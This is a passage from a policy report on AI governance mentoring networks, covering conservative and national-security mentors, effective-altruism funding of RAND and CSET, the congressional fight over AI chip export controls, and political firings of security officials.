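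An aide who took both FAI's and R Street's courses might get conflicting advice. FAI teaches reindustrialisation, and it praised the Trump administration's plan to invest $2 billion in quantum computing companies and foundries as "a major step". R Street's lesson on picking winners would give the aide a reason to oppose that plan. A programme that wants to represent conservatives therefore has to choose which conservatives to represent, or invite both sides.

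Other conservative institutions have worked with FAI or sent people to it. Six of the 38 listed alumni work at the Heritage Foundation, the America First Policy Institute or the American Enterprise Institute. FAI staff also spoke at a conference on conservative technology policy that the American Enterprise Institute co-hosted in early 2025. These institutions may also train people separately, but the shared alumni suggest that FAI's course brings together staff who might otherwise not meet.

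FAI has also started a programme with two organisations outside the conservative movement, Horizon and the Center for a New American Security. Their AI Policy Leadership Network began in spring 2026 with almost 40 people from Congress, the executive branch, think tanks and industry. Members meet senior officials and experts at private dinners in Washington, and have travelled to San Francisco to talk to leaders in AI development. The programme could introduce people from conservative and other networks to each other before they need to work on a bill.

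## Mentors from national security

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), one of FAI's partners in that network, belongs to a field whose experts have long worked for presidents of both parties. AI governance programmes look for mentors in defence, intelligence and security policy because people in these fields tend to keep their contacts when a new president takes office, use terms that neither party objects to, and have made their careers outside effective altruism. But the Trump administration has removed several prominent security officials, and some of the best-known security institutions working on AI have relied heavily on funding from effective altruists.

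### Careers in defence and intelligence

John Shanahan, a retired Air Force lieutenant general, ended a 36-year military career in 2020, according to Just Security's *Lt. Gen. (ret.) John (Jack) N.T. Shanahan*. He therefore served under six presidents, from Reagan to Trump. Late in his career he led Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage, and then became the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center. An officer with that record is likely to know people in agencies, defence companies and research institutes. A new president doesn't replace all of them, though many of the officers Shanahan worked with in 2020 will have retired too.

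Mark Beall was the same centre's first head of strategy and policy. Before that he worked on counterterrorism and the Middle East in the Pentagon's policy offices and was a special assistant to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, according to ACT-IAC's *Mark Beall*. He later co-founded Gladstone AI and co-wrote a report for the State Department on the risks of the most advanced AI. As president of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, he directs its work with Congress and the executive branch, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Mark Beall, Jr*. He has also taught at a business school and led the design of the Pentagon's strategy for teaching its staff about AI, according to Thunderbird School of Global Management's *Mark Beall*. Few academics could tell a newcomer as much about how both Pentagon offices and advocacy groups deal with senators.

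In 2025 Beall spoke in Washington at a conference that FAR.AI, an AI safety non-profit, ran with FAI, CNAS and the RAND Corporation. He called for "a new alliance between innovation and American values, between acceleration and altruism", according to *FAR.AI Launches Inaugural Technical Innovations for AI Policy Conference* (2025). More than 150 people attended, and the speakers included a Democratic congressman and a New York state legislator. In one weekend, a fellow brought by a mentor could have met people from most of the networks that compete for influence over AI policy.

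Security also gives Republicans and Democrats a shared vocabulary. In November 2026, Republican senator Jim Banks and Democratic senator Elizabeth Warren signed a joint statement on AI chips that urged Congress to "cut off the various pathways through which China accesses advanced chips", according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). The two seem unlikely to agree on a statement about bias or disinformation.

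### CSET, RAND and effective altruism

Recruiting security experts would weaken a network's ties to effective altruism only if the experts had no such ties. RAND and the Georgetown think tank CSET are a good test, because Jason Matheny founded CSET and runs RAND.

Matheny directed IARPA, which develops advanced technology for the intelligence agencies, and led White House policy on technology and national security under Biden before joining RAND in July 2022, according to US Congress' *Jason Matheny Biography* (2023). Congress appointed him to the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence in 2018, during Trump's first term, according to ARLIS, a research laboratory at the University of Maryland.

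Politico called Matheny a "luminary" of the effective altruist community. Open Philanthropy gave CSET $55 million before its launch in 2019 and another $42 million in 2021, and CSET had almost no other funding. In April and May 2023, Open Philanthropy gave RAND $15.5 million for research on AI and biosecurity, to be spent at Matheny's discretion, according to *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*. Both institutions have hosted Horizon fellows, and Matheny once sat on Horizon's advisory board. A mentor at CSET in those years could have had both a security background and a salary funded by effective altruism's largest funder.

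Critics also objected to RAND's influence on the Biden administration. In October 2023 Matheny told an internal meeting that RAND's analyses had "informed new export controls" and a major executive action due the following week, according to the Washington Examiner. RAND routinely gives the government analysis, so this doesn't show that a donor steered the advice. A RAND spokesman said that strict guidelines prevent funders from influencing its conclusions. Comparing what RAND's researchers recommended on AI before and after the grants would be more informative.

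Testimony from the same period shows why funders valued RAND. In September 2023 Jeff Alstott, a RAND scientist who had worked with Matheny in the White House, testified to a Senate panel about existential risks from AI. Mitt Romney, then a Republican senator from Utah, said that testimony from Alstott and others had "underscored the fright that exists in my soul". Many effective altruists would recognise Alstott's message, which he delivered as a researcher from an institution that has advised the government since 1948.

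Matheny was still RAND's president in October 2026, when it appointed a new chair in Taiwan policy (RAND, 2026). RAND's AI work now sits largely in a division that includes a Center for AI, Security, and Technology, a Center for the Geopolitics of Artificial General Intelligence and a centre for research on China, according to *Matan Chorev Appointed Vice President and Director* (RAND, 2026). The division's former head, the defence policy expert Jim Mitre, became chief research officer in January, and RAND (2026) listed mentoring young researchers among his duties. Security is prominent in all these appointments, but it was also prominent when Matheny arrived in 2022. He wanted both to make democracies more competitive and to "prevent technological disaster", according to *The Future Could Be Brilliant* (RAND, 2022).

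RAND lists government agencies, foundations and companies among its sponsors and says it relies on philanthropy for questions its clients won't pay for. The list gives no amounts, so it doesn't show whether RAND's AI research depends less on Coefficient Giving than it did in 2023.

For newcomers who want contacts outside effective altruism, the mentor's background therefore matters as well as the institution. According to MATS, McKenna Fitzgerald, whose stream is on crisis preparedness, works at RAND but was previously deputy director of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute. She may be an excellent mentor on Congress, but it would make sense for fellows who want to meet retired military officers to ask whether she can introduce them before applying.

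### The coalition for chip export controls

Security experts and effective altruists have worked together most visibly on export controls. In September 2025 Banks and Warren, whose offices had already written joint letters about Nvidia, submitted the GAIN AI Act as an amendment to the annual defence bill (Congressional Record, 2025).

The bill would have added a step to the licensing process for selling advanced AI chips to China, or to any of about two dozen "countries of concern". A company would first have had to offer the chips publicly to American buyers, then certify that those buyers had been able to accept the offer. It would also have been barred from leaving American orders unfilled or giving foreign buyers a better price.

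Supporters gave different reasons for backing the same text. Banks said on Steve Bannon's podcast that it was "simply an American first amendment", according to Washington Technology's *AI export control bill passes Senate as NDAA amendment* (2025). Warren said small businesses and startups had to wait behind Chinese technology giants. Americans for Responsible Innovation argued in its *Letter to Congress Keep the GAIN AI Act in the NDAA* (2025) that Chinese and American customers compete for the same limited factory capacity, and cited reports that smugglers had taken at least $1 billion of Nvidia chips into China in three months. Microsoft and Amazon, which buy huge numbers of chips, also backed the bill.

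China hawks and effective altruists agree that controls can limit what China's armed forces do with AI. Many effective altruists also worry that Chinese laboratories have too few safeguards. These reasons could lead to different decisions later. If China offered to let inspectors verify a limit on the size of AI systems in return for access to American chips, someone who supports controls to prevent a catastrophe might accept, while someone who wants a lasting military advantage would probably refuse. The two could support the same bills for years before finding out that they disagree.

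Nvidia opposed the GAIN AI Act and compared it to a Biden-era rule restricting chip exports worldwide, which the company said was based on "doomer science fiction", according to Tom's Hardware's *Doomer science fiction* (2025). David Sacks at the White House asked Senate Republicans to drop the bill. The administration feared that it would undermine a strategy of flooding world markets with American technology and would conflict with recent deals on chip sales to China, according to Akin's *White House Pushes Back on GAIN AI Act*.

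Some opponents had no obvious reason to protect Nvidia. *The GAIN AI Act Will Undermine the Global Competitiveness*, from CSIS, a leading security think tank, objected that the bill covered even older chips. In Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), a former Republican congressman recalled voting in 1998 to treat commercial satellites as munitions, which led foreign manufacturers to build satellites without American parts. He feared that chip controls would similarly help Huawei, which shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, up from just over 300,000 a year earlier. The figures fit his argument, but Huawei would probably have grown without new American controls too, because Beijing wants domestic suppliers. A mentor from the security field could reasonably take either side.

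### What happened to the bills

The Senate passed its version of the defence bill, which included the GAIN AI Act, on 9 October 2025. The House version had no such measure. Nvidia and the White House lobbied against the act, and negotiators left it out of the final bill that December, according to Transport Topics' *Nvidia’s Lobbying Pays Off in AI Export Fight*. Banks had already introduced the act as a separate bill with two other Republicans and two Democrats, Warren and the party's Senate leader, but it has not become law.

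Its supporters then moved to stricter proposals. Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, wrote the AI OVERWATCH Act, and Banks and Warren introduced a Senate version in spring 2026. By December Congress was close to passing it together with two related bills.

| Bill | Main rule | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GAIN AI Act | American buyers get the first chance to buy advanced chips | Left out of the 2025 defence bill |
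| AI OVERWATCH Act | No sales of chips at the level of Nvidia's Blackwell line to China for at least 18 months | Cleared for the 2026 defence bill |
| Chip Security Act | Exported chips need location tracking or inventory monitoring | Cleared for the 2026 defence bill |
| MATCH Act | Allies face pressure to restrict sales of chipmaking equipment | Cleared for the 2026 defence bill |

On 3 December, the negotiators got the approval of the last lawmaker they needed, Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Both chambers still had to pass the defence bill, as they have every year for half a century. At a hearing the same day, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the best chips should go to American companies. Banks asked why, if so, Nvidia had spent $5 million lobbying against his earlier bill.

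Lau and colleagues attribute part of the momentum to a scandal in November over Huang's relationship with a woman whom American officials suspected of working for Chinese intelligence. Beijing calls the allegation unfounded. But the coalition was already gaining support. In July, sources expected all three bills to be in the Senate's main package of amendments, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee had approved versions of each with bipartisan support, according to the Office of Senator Jim Banks (2026). The White House had also softened its position. It had not endorsed the bills by mid-November but had suggested provisions on Chinese companies' use of chips in overseas data centres.

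The hardest fight was among Republicans. When Mast's bill came before his committee in January 2026, the activist Laura Loomer called it "pro-China sabotage disguised as oversight", and Sacks endorsed a post accusing its supporters of trying to limit Trump's authority. Mast replied that Sacks could advise the president to sell chips to China, but that he himself advised against it, according to Newsmax's *GOP Rift* (2026). A mentor who worked on these bills would have gained the trust of the offices of Banks, a Republican, and Warren, a Democrat, but perhaps lost that of the White House.

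### Jen Easterly and the National Security Council

Loomer also took part in two disputes over security officials' jobs. On 29 July 2025 the US Military Academy at West Point announced that Jen Easterly would hold a distinguished chair in its social sciences department. She had graduated from the academy, served in the Army for 20 years and directed the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, under Biden. The chair is effectively a mentoring post, since it exists to bring cadets into contact with accomplished leaders.

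Loomer objected on X that "Biden holdovers" at the Pentagon were undermining Trump. The next day the Army secretary, Dan Driscoll, ordered West Point to end the agreement. An Army spokesperson said only that the service wanted future officers "best prepared to meet the demands of the modern battlefield". The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, wrote that "we're not turning cadets into censorship activists", according to News4JAX's *Army secretary directs West Point to rescind appointment of Biden-era cybersecurity director* (2025). Republicans had long accused CISA of censorship for its work against false claims about elections and COVID-19. Easterly denied the accusation.

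Loomer also linked Easterly to a short-lived government board on disinformation. CISA did not run that board, according to Axios' *Army rescinds Biden cyber official's job offer after Laura Loomer pressure* (2025), and the board's former director said she had never worked with Easterly. The sequence of events suggests that Loomer's post prompted the order to rescind her West Point appointment, though the Army did not say so. Easterly wrote afterwards, "I'll keep mentoring", according to CyberScoop's *Army Secretary forces West Point to rescind appointment given to Easterly* (2025).

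Driscoll also ordered West Point to stop outside groups from choosing its staff or shaping its lectures while it reviewed its hiring. The order would have applied to a fellowship that wanted to supply the academy with speakers on AI, whatever the speakers' politics. A private programme could still have hired Easterly, so the case limits security mentors most where the government is the host.

In April 2025 Loomer gave Trump a list of officials she considered disloyal. Within weeks, at least 20 people lost their jobs at the National Security Council, the White House staff that co-ordinates security policy, according to *US National Security Council thinned by recent firings, sources say* (Slattery, 2025). Trump confirmed that he had fired "some" but played down her influence. Those removed included David Feith, the senior director for technology and national security, who had served in the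 State Department in Trump's first term. Lawfare describes him and two other senior directors who lost their posts as conservative Republicans with decades of security experience. Having worked for Biden therefore can't explain the removals. In May the White House decided to cut the council's staff of 350 by about half. An official involved called the council "the ultimate Deep State", according to Axios' *Scoop* (2025).

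These cases made the news because they were unusual, and most people in defence and intelligence kept their jobs. They still weaken the idea that a security career protects a mentor from politics. Loomer seems to have had more success against individuals than against the chip bill. One official can cancel an appointment in a day, but stopping the bill meant persuading many members of Congress who had their own reasons to support it. A newcomer whose only good contact is a senior director at the White House is therefore more exposed than one who knows several people in Congress.

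### The slant of security mentors

Critics can also object to what security mentors teach. Someone who has spent 20 years planning for war with China may treat every question about AI as a question about who will win. Banks described "an AI arms race with the Chinese Communist Party" when he introduced his Senate bill, according to the Senate Banking Committee (2026). A fellow who starts from that view may not ask whether the two countries could agree to limits. She may also learn to accept secrecy. If her mentor says that classified evidence supports a claim, she can't check or cite that evidence. Questions about surveillance at home may also never come up.

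At FAR.AI's 2026 conference, Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser who also worked at the National Security Agency, discussed the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon over military use of Anthropic's models. Drawing on lessons from Edward Snowden's leaks about surveillance, she argued that the public needs enough transparency to trust that the government uses AI in ways consistent with civil liberties. People who lived through that scandal may understand the danger better than a researcher who has only read about it. But she also argued that accountability must rest with the officials who hold the classified information. A civil liberties lawyer might answer that those officials are the people outsiders most need to check.

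The reply is stronger on international agreements. Cold War arms treaties depended on satellites and inspectors, and people from the armed forces and intelligence agencies knew how to use them. A mentor with that experience could help a fellow design an agreement that both sides could verify, even if the mentor doubted that China would sign it. Programmes could test for a slant by comparing papers written under security mentors with papers by other fellows who began with similar interests, and counting how many in each group recommend talks with China or limits on surveillance.

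If the mentors of Leah, the invented fellow, lean one way, her paper on tracking exported chips might miss some questions. A former intelligence officer would probably ask her which method catches smugglers soonest. A civil liberties lawyer would ask who else could see the location data, and whether the government might later demand it for chips inside the United States. A treaty specialist would ask whether China could trust the same device enough to accept it in an agreement. Bill Foster, a Democratic sponsor of the Chip Security Act, supports tracking and told the 2026 conference that democracies should govern computing power together. Leah could support the bill and still recommend limits on who sees the data, provided that someone raises the question before she finishes the paper.
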